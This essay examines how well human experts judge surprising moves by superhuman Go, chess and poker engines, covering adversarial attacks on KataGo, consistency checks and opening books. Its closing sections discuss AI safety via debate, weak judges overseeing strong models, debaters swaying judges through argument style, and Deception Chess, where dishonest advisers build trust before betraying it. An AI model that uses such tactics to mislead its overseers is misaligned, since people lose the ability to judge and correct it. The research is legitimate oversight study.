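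Shin and colleagues concluded that memorising engine moves could not fully explain the players' improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the researchers found a similar rise in quality when they left those moves out. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had become new by move 21. It rose too in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices.

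In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player disputes this. The player argues that Go players memorise local sequences for the corners, which hardly affect each other early in the game, rather than whole boards. In one of the player's own practice games, the position was new from move 7, yet through move 36 both sides played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Leaving out KataGo's first choice doesn't remove memorised moves either, because an early position often has more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and experts know many of them.

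This is a convincing objection to the tests for memorisation. But the player goes further and concludes that engines have had little effect on human performance. An earlier study by a related group found no improvement after move 60, and a typical game lasts about 240 moves. The player says that the first 60 moves seldom decide the result and involve only five to ten real decisions.

A professional makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.60 percentage points per move comes to 18 percentage points. On an empty board, the player's engine gives White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, so one point of territory is worth about 16 percentage points. Modern professionals therefore gain slightly more than one point of territory by move 60. The conversion is rough because changes in win rate don't simply add up. A one-point gain can decide a close game, but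 not most games.

The lack of improvement after move 60 is weaker evidence than it looks. As the player points out in an appendix, a side with a 10% chance of winning can't lose 15 percentage points, and it has to play much worse moves to lose even a few. Many games are already lopsided by their later stages, so this measure would barely register better play in them.

Memorising better corner sequences also improves play, even if it is only copying. In *how has NN go engines changed way the top people play*, RobertJasiek describes strong amateurs he couldn't beat after they had studied with engines. He began to study the same way and noticed an effect on his own level after nine months. His experience suggests that such study has practical value, but it doesn't show whether he and his opponents had learned to judge positions or only to open the game better.

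The rise in quality also may not reflect better judgement of engine moves, because the players' moves were scored using KataGo, and they had been studying KataGo and similar engines. A professional who adopted one of KataGo's mistakes would have received a higher score for it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's moves to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether chess players could learn to predict an engine's moves in positions they hadn't seen. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured with lines it rejected.

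AlphaZero's network turns every position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, whose weighted sum was at least as high along the favoured line as along the rejected one:

v · z₍t₎(favoured) ≥ v · z₍t₎(rejected), at every step t.

Many lists of weights can meet this condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most entries at zero. They called this list a concept. If the same weights also separate good lines from bad ones in other positions, AlphaZero's plans in all these positions may share an idea.

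Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. For each concept, they first took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Then they checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, and dropped the 27.1% that failed this test. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

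Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
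| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even at 0.32, the gain is more than two standard errors from zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

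It is harder to say what the grandmasters had learned, because they had no comparison group. When the researchers trained the early version of AlphaZero on a concept's positions, it learned more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may have just noticed that AlphaZero's answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this less likely with players who constantly look for unobvious ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

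The puzzles also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is different from playing strength. Facebook AI (2019) found that its Go engine stopped getting better at predicting professionals' moves less than a tenth of the way through training but kept getting stronger.

The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of whether they understood the moves. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop with 9.Be3, while AlphaZero played 9.Bg5. Black attacks the bishop with the pawn move 9...h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is the black pawn on h6, which leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is still on h7.

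A player who knows about the pawn understands 9.Bg5 well enough to catch mistakes, because they can tell when the sacrifice would fail. But that explanation covers only one position. In the other published puzzle for the same concept, White plays a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles share. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so some prediction was possible even though no one could state the idea.

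The grandmasters knew the individual ideas, such as provoking a weakness, but not this way of combining them. This fits what researchers have found inside chess networks. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero's network contains many human concepts, although it was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network of grandmaster strength and detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

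### Adding an expert to the engine

If experts can spot an engine's errors, an expert with an engine should do better than the engine alone. Correspondence chess is a good way to test this, because the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use engines and players have days to think about a move.

Experts once added a great deal to the play of chess software. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a leading correspondence player using ordinary PC software, beat the chess supercomputer Hydra 2½–½, according to an account copied into the forum thread *What is the longest game ever played in Correspondence in ICCF Championship?*. The account assumes that Hydra would have won every game against the software alone. Kasparov, as quoted in *The Rise and Fall*, concluded from tournaments for teams of humans and engines that a weak player with a machine and a better process is superior to a very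 powerful machine alone.

Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, gives a detailed example from a tournament that began in 2017. Against Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, he played 12.Bd3, which lets Black trap a white knight. Engines rejected the move for days because it seemed to lose a piece. But White has a bishop sacrifice on h7 four moves later, and when Edwards ran his engine from that point, its analysis confirmed that White was winning. He had once written a book about this type of sacrifice.

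Edwards had found a real error in the engine's evaluation and understood why it was wrong, but he relied on the engine to confirm his idea. He contributed by knowing which rejected line was worth re-examining.

Edwards maintains that the best players still don't let their computers choose the moves. But the three wins he uses as examples come from events that began between 2014 and 2017, before neural networks had transformed the leading engines. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that neural-network engines changed everything, and that the main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions with fixed pawns. He tried this in the world championship final that began in 2020. He needed 37 moves to force one pawn advance and thought the next would take more than 50, which the fifty-move rule doesn't allow. The game was drawn. A correspondence player quoted by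 Milos (2021), in *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?*, said he had often improved on Stockfish 9's play but found it much more difficult with newer versions.

Edwards won that final on a tiebreak after four players tied for first. Of its 136 games, 119 were draws, and 13 of the 17 wins came against a single player. The other 16 players produced only four wins in 120 games against each other, and Edwards attributes one of his two wins in the event to a clerical error. In the next final, which ran from 2022 to 2025, ten players shared the title and 126 games were drawn. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten games were wins only because a player had died.

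Results in correspondence chess seem to depend more on hardware than on human judgement. Edwards says that Russian players finished near the bottom of a recent correspondence olympiad mainly because sanctions had cut them off from powerful computers.

These results don't prove that the experts contribute nothing, because both sides in every game have an expert and an engine. A direct test would match an expert and an engine against the same engine alone. Milos predicted that a top correspondence player would draw all 100 games of a match against Stockfish, but nobody had played such a match. Even 100 draws would be hard to interpret. If a modern engine with days to think almost never turns a drawn position into a lost one, an expert who could recognise such a mistake would rarely see one.

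## What a win, a track record and an expert's objection show about one move

Unlike modern correspondence chess, the cases from other games include several real engine errors, along with sound moves that experts rejected.

| Move | First expert reaction | Later verdict | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook's tenth move, 1990 | Tinsley said Chinook would regret it | Losing mistake | Proof | Up to six years |
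| TD-Gammon's opening split, 1992 | Contrary to 30 years of expert practice | Best or close to best | Rollouts | About three years |
| Deep Blue's 44...Rd1, 1997 | Possibly mistaken for deep calculation | Result of a bug | The builders' account | One night for the builders, years for the public |
| Deep Blue's 37.Be4, 1997 | Too good for a computer | Sound | Later engines | 20 years until Kasparov's apology |
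| AlphaGo's shoulder hit, 2016 | Transmission error or bad move | Sound, one of several good moves | A stronger engine | Nearly four years |
| AlphaGo's reply to Lee's wedge, 2016 | Mistake or hidden plan | Mistake | Professional analysis and AlphaGo's own later estimate | About a day |
| AlphaGo's cut in game 5, 2016 | Redmond called it a mistake | Probably sound, though a later move lost the group | Professional analysis with AlphaGo's data | About six months |
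| Claudico's huge bets, 2015 | Mistakes | Size defensible, some hands badly chosen | Theory, the players' analysis and Libratus's success | Up to two years |
| Pluribus's donk bets, 2019 | Usually a mistake | Unknown | Nothing yet | Still open |
| KataGo's ring-shaped groups, 2022 | Blunders that an amateur would avoid | Blunders | Counting liberties | A few moves |
| KataGo's corner approach against Shin, 2026 | Weird, but not clearly a mistake | Unknown | Nothing yet | Still open |

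In the cases that have been settled, experts who objected to a move were right about as often as they were wrong. How long it took to settle a case depended mainly on how the move could be checked. Anyone can count liberties, but checking the shoulder hit convincingly required a stronger engine.

Opinions of a move often changed before there was much new evidence about it. Two days after AlphaGo played the shoulder hit, the blog post *Some questions after move 37* (2016) already credited the move with a later significance that no human could have calculated. It also raised the possibility that people would one day talk about the move as they talk about Deep Blue's. The main new evidence by then was that AlphaGo had won the game.

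### What one win shows

Take some invented figures. A strong program wins 98% of its games after a sound move in a certain position and 95% after a mistake. An observer thinks the program's move is equally likely to be either, and then the program wins. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the move was sound is now

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.508, or 50.8%.

The win has raised the observer's confidence by less than one percentage point, because the program would almost certainly have won anyway. A loss would be more informative. It would lower the chance that the move was sound to

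(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.286, or 28.6%.

AlphaGo's loss in game 4 was better evidence that it had made a mistake somewhere than its win in game 2 was that it had played a good move. But the loss alone was not enough to identify which of AlphaGo's 90 moves in game 4 was the mistake.

More games from the same position would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 98% and 95% at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

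(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.03² ≈ 585

games with each move. A slightly more exact formula gives about 590. Players almost never repeat a middlegame position that often, so in practice only a rollout can supply the games.

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson uses AlphaGo's shoulder hit to ask when commanders should follow surprising advice from a computer. He relies on a single result when he calls the move "brilliant because it proved to be decisive".

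### What an objection shows

An expert may prefer a different move without thinking the engine's move is a mistake. Shin Jinseo, whom Korean fans nickname after artificial intelligence, plays the engine's suggested move 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%, according to 羊城晚报. Even he usually chooses a different move, though he would call few of the engine's choices mistakes.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of a program's moves are errors, and that an expert objects to 60% of the errors and 5% of the sound moves. Over 10,000 moves, this gives the following totals.

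| | Expert objects | Expert does not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound moves | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All moves | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

The expert objects to 610 moves, of which 120, or about 20%, are errors. Most of the objections are therefore wrong, but a move the expert objects to is still ten times as likely to be an error as a move picked at random from the program's play. Checking only those 610 moves, 6% of the total, would find 60% of the program's errors.

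If the program improves until only 0.2% of its moves are errors, and the expert's judgement stays the same, then over 10,000 moves the expert objects to 12 of the 20 errors and 499 of the 9,980 sound moves. Only 12 of those 511 objections, or 2.3%, are right, because there are fewer errors to find. At these rates of objection, an objection is more likely right than wrong only if the program errs on more than 7.7% of its moves.

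The errors a stronger program still makes are probably also harder to see. If the expert notices only 20% of them, 0.8% of the expert's objections are right.

An error rate of 2% is plausible for Go engines in close games. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used KataGo to grade 200 games between various engines and 200 between human professionals. They counted a move as an error if it was more than three points worse than KataGo's choice. The engines made errors on 2.1% of their moves and the professionals on 4.4% before one side's chance of winning passed 90%.

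When Cerioli and colleagues counted the rest of each game up to move 200, the engines' rate rose to 21%, compared with 5% for the professionals. Engines give away points when they are far ahead, and they play on in hopeless positions where people would resign. An expert who objects to an engine's late moves may therefore often be right that they lose points but wrong to think the loss matters. The study's figures also depend on KataGo, which may rate engines of similar design too highly.

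An expert who misjudges the score is especially likely to object to a safe move, because someone who thinks a game is close has good reason to condemn a move that gives up two points. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that towards the end of AlphaGo's first game against Lee, Redmond said the game was still "very close", while Hassabis, who knew AlphaGo's evaluation, was sure AlphaGo was winning.

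Agreement between experts adds much evidence only if they judge independently. With the original figures, two independent objections would raise the chance of an error from 2% to 75%. But the people who doubted the shoulder hit all relied on the same principle about the fourth line. If a second expert objects whenever the first does, and for the same reason, the chance stays at 20%, the same as after one objection.

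Experts can also become more reluctant to object. After game 4, the 9-dan Song Taegon said that people had started to rethink moves they once considered bad, according to Google. If the expert in the example became half as likely to object to any move, sound or not, a move they objected to would still have a 20% chance of being an error. But the expert would miss 70% of errors instead of 40%.

Some evidence suggests that a judge much weaker than chess programs can still be useful. *Playing Chess With the Devil* reports that people choosing between the moves of several programs beat those programs playing alone, even when the people were far from master strength. However, they could use the programs' disagreements to identify which positions to examine, and recent results in correspondence chess suggest that little of their advantage over programs alone remains.

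### Which cases people remember

The cases in the table became known because they were striking, so they can't show how often experts are right. A sound move that looks sound attracts little attention, and so does a correct objection to an ordinary error.

*Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) describes a program trained to predict which moves users of a chess website would call brilliant. Moves that both a weak and a strong engine rated highly were less likely to be called brilliant. This suggests that famous brilliant moves tend to be ones a weaker judge would have rejected, so a collection of them would make weaker judges look worse than they are. The website's users were anonymous, however, and may not share experts' taste.

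Selective retelling can greatly change how reliable an expert seems. In the invented example, the expert made 490 wrong objections and 120 right ones. If people retell one in ten of the wrong objections and one in a hundred of the right ones, their audience hears roughly 41 wrong objections for every right one and concludes that the expert is wrong 98% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If the rates are reversed, as they might be among admirers of Tinsley, the expert seems to be right 71% of the time.

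The stories people retell about AlphaGo seem to favor cases where the experts' objections were wrong. Dean retold the shoulder hit in November 2026, more than ten years after the match. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that Go experts had found errors in AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, but far fewer people remember this. AlphaGo won all five of those games, which may be why few people cared whether the experts were right.

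AlphaGo's most famous error was its reply to Lee's wedge, but people mostly remember the wedge. In July 2026, 羊城晚报 was still calling the wedge a divine move.

Simpson's examples of "unpredictable brilliance" have a similar bias, because they all come from systems that won. Besides the shoulder hit, they include Libratus's betting, AlphaZero's queen sacrifices and a program that beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated air combat. They show that surprising moves can be good, but not how often surprising moves are good.

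### Measuring how often experts are wrong

A fair estimate of how reliable experts' objections are would need a random sample of engine moves from positions with proven answers. Experts would judge each move without knowing who played it or how the game ended, and researchers would record every verdict. If experts wrongly objected to 5% of sound moves, measuring that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence would take about 1,800 judgements of sound moves. If they caught 60% of errors, measuring that rate to within ten points with the same confidence would take about 92 errors.

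If the program errs on 2% of its moves, a random sample would need about 4,600 moves to contain 92 errors. Because the researchers know which moves are errors, they could instead include extra errors deliberately and correct for the oversampling afterwards. They would also need many experts, since a thousand verdicts from one person reveal little about anyone else.

The material for such a test already exists. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) checks the moves that two chess engines' networks chose without search against endgame tablebases. It reports more than 280,000 positions in which Stockfish's network chose a move that threw away a win or a draw. These positions have only three to five pieces, though, so experts' results on them might not apply to a middlegame.

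Nobody seems to have given experts such a test. Anderson and colleagues came close with their online quiz, but its participants had to spot blunders by human players. In the largest related experiment, people judged whether a player had received help from an engine. Pinhata's *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* reports that the economist and grandmaster David Smerdon showed seven games to each of more than 4,000 people. They could see an engine's evaluation after every move, yet they were right only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Those with more than ten years' experience were right 58% of the time.

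Smerdon also ran a tournament in which he secretly gave some players engine moves. Accusations of cheating were correct 69% of the time. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, not how many engine moves the opponent had played. This suggests that a player's opinion of an opponent's moves partly reflects how the player's own game is going, though it doesn't measure whether people can recognise a bad move. An expert who is losing to an engine may judge its moves less reliably than one who is only watching.

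Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, tested judgements of whole positions by asking 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon to choose the correct evaluation of each from four options. The stronger half were right 42% of the time and the weaker half 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. The players then saw the answers of an adviser who was rated above all of them and was right 75% of the time. When they knew his rating and disagreed with him, they kept their own answer about half the time. These were mostly club players, and engines supplied the correct answers. Still, the result shows that people may stick to an objection even when they have good reason to think the other party judges better.

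### When a track record stops applying

A long record of wins shows that a program usually plays well enough to beat its opponents, but not that nearly all its moves are right. Experts assumed that two leading programs for the board game awari were almost perfect until other researchers solved the game. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that the programs had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

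Even an accurate error rate is an average over many kinds of position. Suppose that a program errs on 1% of its moves in ordinary positions and 21% in unusual ones, which make up a twentieth of the total. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%.

If the expert objects at the same rates as before, a move they object to has an 11% chance of being an error in an ordinary position and a 76% chance in an unusual one. Experts also have less experience of unusual positions, so they may reject more sound moves there. If they object to 20% of the sound moves in unusual positions instead of 5%, the chance of error falls from 76% to 44%, which is still far above the program's average error rate.

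Researchers have measured differences at least as large as those in this invented example. Husna and Müller found that KataGo, with a short search, chose a winning move in 99.7% of one set of 371 Go endgames but only 73.6% of 22 published puzzles, and nobody could have predicted the second figure from the first. Many positions in the larger set had four or more winning moves, while the puzzles had only one or two.

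Chess networks vary in the same way. Sadmine and colleagues found that Stockfish's network chose wrongly in fewer than 2% of positions overall, but in 9.6% of the drawn positions with a queen against a rook. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, the network rarely went wrong, but 87% of its mistakes came when White was already attacking the pawn. People seldom miss such a capture, so an expert's objection there would deserve special attention. Both engines in the study made far fewer mistakes once they could search.

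Search does not always correct the problem. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela Chess Zero failed to find a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. Only 7.4% of its search went to the check that begins the winning line, partly because its policy network gave a higher probability to another move. The winning side is already behind and must make a sacrifice, and the benefit appears only at the end of the line. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against Stockfish in which Leela missed a forced mate in five moves that an older kind of search would have found almost instantly. Leela's excellent results against strong opponents did not indicate that it would fail in either position.

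A record can also become outdated when opponents adapt. Simpson makes this point about war, where an enemy changes tactics in response to a system that performed well in training. KataGo's long record against ordinary opponents likewise did not carry over to the adversary that researchers trained against it.

Simpson argues that a commander who receives a surprising recommendation can judge it only by the system's general reliability, because the recommendation conflicts with the principles the commander would normally use. But someone deciding whether to accept a move that an expert has just rejected should use the program's reliability when experts object. In the example with 10,000 moves, that figure is 80%, compared with 98% overall. Estimating it for a real program would require a record of every disagreement, including the ones nobody found interesting.

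## Checking a move when the right answer is unknown

To count how often an engine was right when it disagreed with experts, researchers need a correct verdict on each disputed move, and nobody has one for most middlegame positions. They can still catch some errors by comparing an evaluation with another that should match it, or by playing the position out until it reaches a result that anyone can check.

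### Comparing an engine with itself

If an engine scores a chess position as winning and its mirror image as drawn, at least one score is wrong, and a beginner can see this without knowing who is winning. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to test Leela Chess Zero on four rules. Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with the turn to move, should not change the evaluation for the player whose turn it is. Turning or reflecting the board should not change it either, provided there are no pawns and nobody can castle. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. The evaluation should also barely change after the engine's recommended move, because it already assumes best play.

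The researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 pawnless positions at random. Leela examined 400 positions for each evaluation, enough for superhuman play. It scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so a gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win.

| Test | Positions | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
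|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Leela may have done worst on the turned boards partly because the researchers tried seven changes of orientation for each position and recorded the largest gap. Large gaps are rare in every row, but 0.03% of 400,000 is about 120 positions. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero because White could now checkmate.

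More search reduced the violations, but slowly. When Leela examined eight times as many positions, violations after recommended moves fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly altered and combined positions to make the gap as large as possible, and it found up to nine times as many violations as random sampling did.

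To see what these tests miss, write each evaluation as the correct value plus an error, e. Two equivalent positions s and s′ have the same correct value, so the gap between their evaluations is

e(s) − e(s′).

A gap of 0.5 means that at least one evaluation is wrong by 0.25 or more, without indicating which. If both are wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel and the consistency check misses them. An engine that evaluated every position as a draw would pass all four tests. The same cancellation helped Tesauro when TD-Gammon compared two backgammon plays, because he only needed to rank them.

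An engine can pass a symmetry check by design and still misjudge positions. The KataGo opening books, which collect long analyses of Go openings on small boards, store all eight orientations of a position as a single entry. Every orientation therefore gets the same evaluation, yet the books have contained many errors. Comparing each position's evaluation with the next can also reveal a mistake too late. In game 4 against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances fell only several moves after its mistake, so this check would not have detected a problem until then.

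A violation of a consistency rule proves an error only if the rule has no exceptions. On a nine-by-nine board, for example, an opening that leads to a draw under Japanese scoring with a komi of 6 normally also leads to a draw under Chinese-style scoring with a komi of 7. KataGo Opening Books describes an exception, a line that is probably a draw under Japanese scoring and a loss for Black under Chinese-style scoring, because the two systems count one kind of local stand-off differently. An engine would be right to evaluate that line differently under each system.

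### Letting the engine look longer

Comparing a short analysis with a long one also misses the positions that both misjudge. If their verdicts differ on 2% of positions, their error rates must add up to at least 2%, but the total is higher if they share any errors.

The KataGo books show how often verdicts change in practice. KataGo builds each book as a tree starting from the empty board. At each step it selects positions in the tree, searches for the best move not yet there, and adds it. Because the search cannot choose a move already in the tree, KataGo runs thousands of simulations on moves it would otherwise have barely examined. For the nine-by-nine books, a single search can use 500,000 visits.

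On the seven-by-seven board, KataGo's evaluations of the main lines in the first five to seven moves hardly changed while the book grew to 50 times its earlier size. On the eight-by-eight board, several evaluations of important lines changed. A line could look perfectly even after millions of visits and then turn out to lose.

The nine-by-nine books grew by about 70% in February 2026, and some lines changed from draws to wins or losses, or the reverse. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines considered draws remained draws, and that the books' creator knows of no major opening whose verdict completely reversed. Many of the large changes affected moves that had looked nearly level but already had a win rate a few points below the best move's, or a clearly worse estimated score, so a reader of the old books had some reason to doubt them.

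More search helps only if the network correctly evaluates good positions when the search reaches them. KataGo's earlier networks initially gave a low rating to a first move by Black at the 3-4 point, where the third and fourth lines cross, but rated it playable after deep analysis. An earlier attempt at an opening book used hundreds of millions of visits and still found nothing wrong with the move. In 2023, KataGo trained for about three months on nine-by-nine games alone, and the resulting network produced a different reply for White. That reply seems to win, though this is still uncertain.

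*Wacky 9x9 book refinements*, a forum thread by the books' creator, describes another reversal. The old book rated White's eighth move in a common opening as bad and possibly losing under Japanese scoring. Anzai Nobuaki's Japanese guide to nine-by-nine openings also recommended other moves, because Black has many stones nearby. The expert and the engine agreed, but the newer analysis suggests that the move is probably fine.

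White's defence depends on a surprising move, eight moves later, at the edge of a fight. The search examined that move because the old network had given it a probability of 19%, but rejected it after missing White's best continuation once Black captured a stone. That continuation leaves another stone in danger and goes deeper into Black's area.

### Asking another engine

Analysts can also agree for decades and still be wrong. Published solutions of seven-by-seven Go generally concluded that Black wins by nine points before komi under Japanese scoring. In 2020, people working with KataGo found a cut for White that was missing from earlier solutions. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) gives the likely result as eight points, though this is unproved. A program by Chou and colleagues had found the critical moves in 2011, but they did not publish the result under Japanese scoring,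 and the new line changes the outcome only under that system.

A second engine's agreement, like a second expert's objection, is much weaker evidence if the same cause can mislead both. Suppose two engines each wrongly call 2% of positions won or lost. If their errors are independent, an agreed verdict is wrong about 0.04% of the time. If they share half of their errors, it is wrong about 1% of the time, or 25 times as often. Adding a third and a fourth engine with the same shared errors would hardly reduce that rate.

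Engines that learn by self-play can easily share errors, because their training games may all lack the same positions. The ring attack worked on several leading engines besides KataGo, so their agreement about a ring would have been weak evidence that they were right.

KataGo's specialised nine-by-nine network has "randomly different blind spots" from the main networks, according to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*. That makes it useful for checking their evaluations, but it began as a copy of a main network, so it may have kept some of that network's errors.

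When engines disagree about a move, the disagreement shows that the move needs checking but not which engine is right. *News From the Main Semeai World* (2026), from a website about the 1713 Go problem Igo Hatsuyôron 120, describes a variation that one KataGo network tends to play as White and another rates as clearly better for Black. The site's author attributes this to the second network having analysed the variation less, but an observer who didn't know that could not have told which network to believe.

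### Searching for a refutation

All these comparisons rely on some engine's evaluation, but the result of a game, which the rules decide, can also reveal an error. If an engine makes a disputed move and rates the resulting position as almost certainly won, researchers can train an opponent to beat the engine from that position. If the opponent wins, the engine either misjudged the position or made a mistake later in the game.

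To distinguish these explanations, the researchers can work back through the lost game, as Schaeffer's team did for Chinook's tenth move. If they find no better later move for the engine, the disputed move is the most likely cause of the loss, but they can't be sure without a proof like that team's.

A refutation is good evidence that a move is a mistake, even if nobody understands how the opponent found it. Failing to find a refutation is much weaker evidence that the move is sound, because a better opponent might still find one, as the new attacks on the repaired KataGo showed.

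### Two advisers and a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed a way for people to use refutations that they can't find or evaluate alone. They begin with Go. If AlphaZero recommends a move, a weaker player can't judge it directly. But another copy of AlphaZero can suggest a reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends, when even a beginner can count the score.

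"AI safety via debate" proposes the same procedure for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems state their answers and take turns making short arguments, then a person judges which one gave the most true, useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Whether a Go move is correct depends on an enormous tree of continuations, of which the judge sees only one path. If both sides play perfectly, that path is enough, because its final result equals the minimax value of the starting position. Irving and colleagues generalize this using complexity theory. A judge who hears one adviser can confirm only claims that have a short, checkable proof, a class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class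 that researchers believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in games of limited length.

But real debaters make mistakes. A debate between two copies of a Go engine is a game of self-play. If neither copy notices that a ring of stones is about to die, neither will play the capturing move, and the judge will see nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues want debaters of similar strength, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest using the same network for both, which makes the debaters equally strong but also gives them the same blind spots. A debater with different training might notice that the ring is in danger, but it would be harder to match the two in strength.

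The judge also learns less about a single move than the Go example suggests. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can easily see who won a game but not which moves were mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested its method on images of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see an image, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, revealed six pixels between them to a weak classifier. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. In those debates, the dishonest program had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its claim during the debate, accuracy was only 74.4%. Anyone checking a move should likewise ask an expert who objects to it to name the refutation at the start, because a critic who can keep switching objections is much harder to answer.

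Debates in words don't end with a countable score. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate with language models (AI systems that produce text) as both debaters and judges. On one group of tasks, weak judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but only about as accurate as when they answered with no help. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the outcome on a set of factual questions depended on the judge's general ability but hardly on the debaters'. This is encouraging if the judge is capable, but the experiment assumed that the debaters would really argue against each other.

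People can also respond to how a debater presents a case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. They changed the style of argument on one side, sometimes the correct side and sometimes the incorrect one. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only altered debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. The judge of a Go debate cannot be swayed this way if the players finish the game and the judge only counts the score.

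### The Deception Chess games

In October 2023, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, began planning chess games in which a weak player would take advice from stronger players, some of them dishonest. The advisers could discuss moves but could not settle an argument by playing the game out. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports the first game. The player, Alex, had a strength of roughly 800 to 900 on the American rating scale, and the three advisers were at around 1500 to 1600. Alex played against a computer program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Zane advised honestly, while the other two advisers tried to make Alex lose. Alex knew that some of the advice was dishonest but not whose.

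Alex won after about two and a half hours, yet he was 70% confident that one of the dishonest advisers, aphyer, was the honest one. He had concentrated on judging the suggested moves, which he found much easier than thinking of good moves himself. His suspicion also led him to reject good advice. Near the end, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, and Alex refused because the sacrifice looked like a trick. Aphyer had given mostly good advice to build trust, expecting a longer game in which to betray it, so the win doesn't show that Alex could have resisted determined sabotage.

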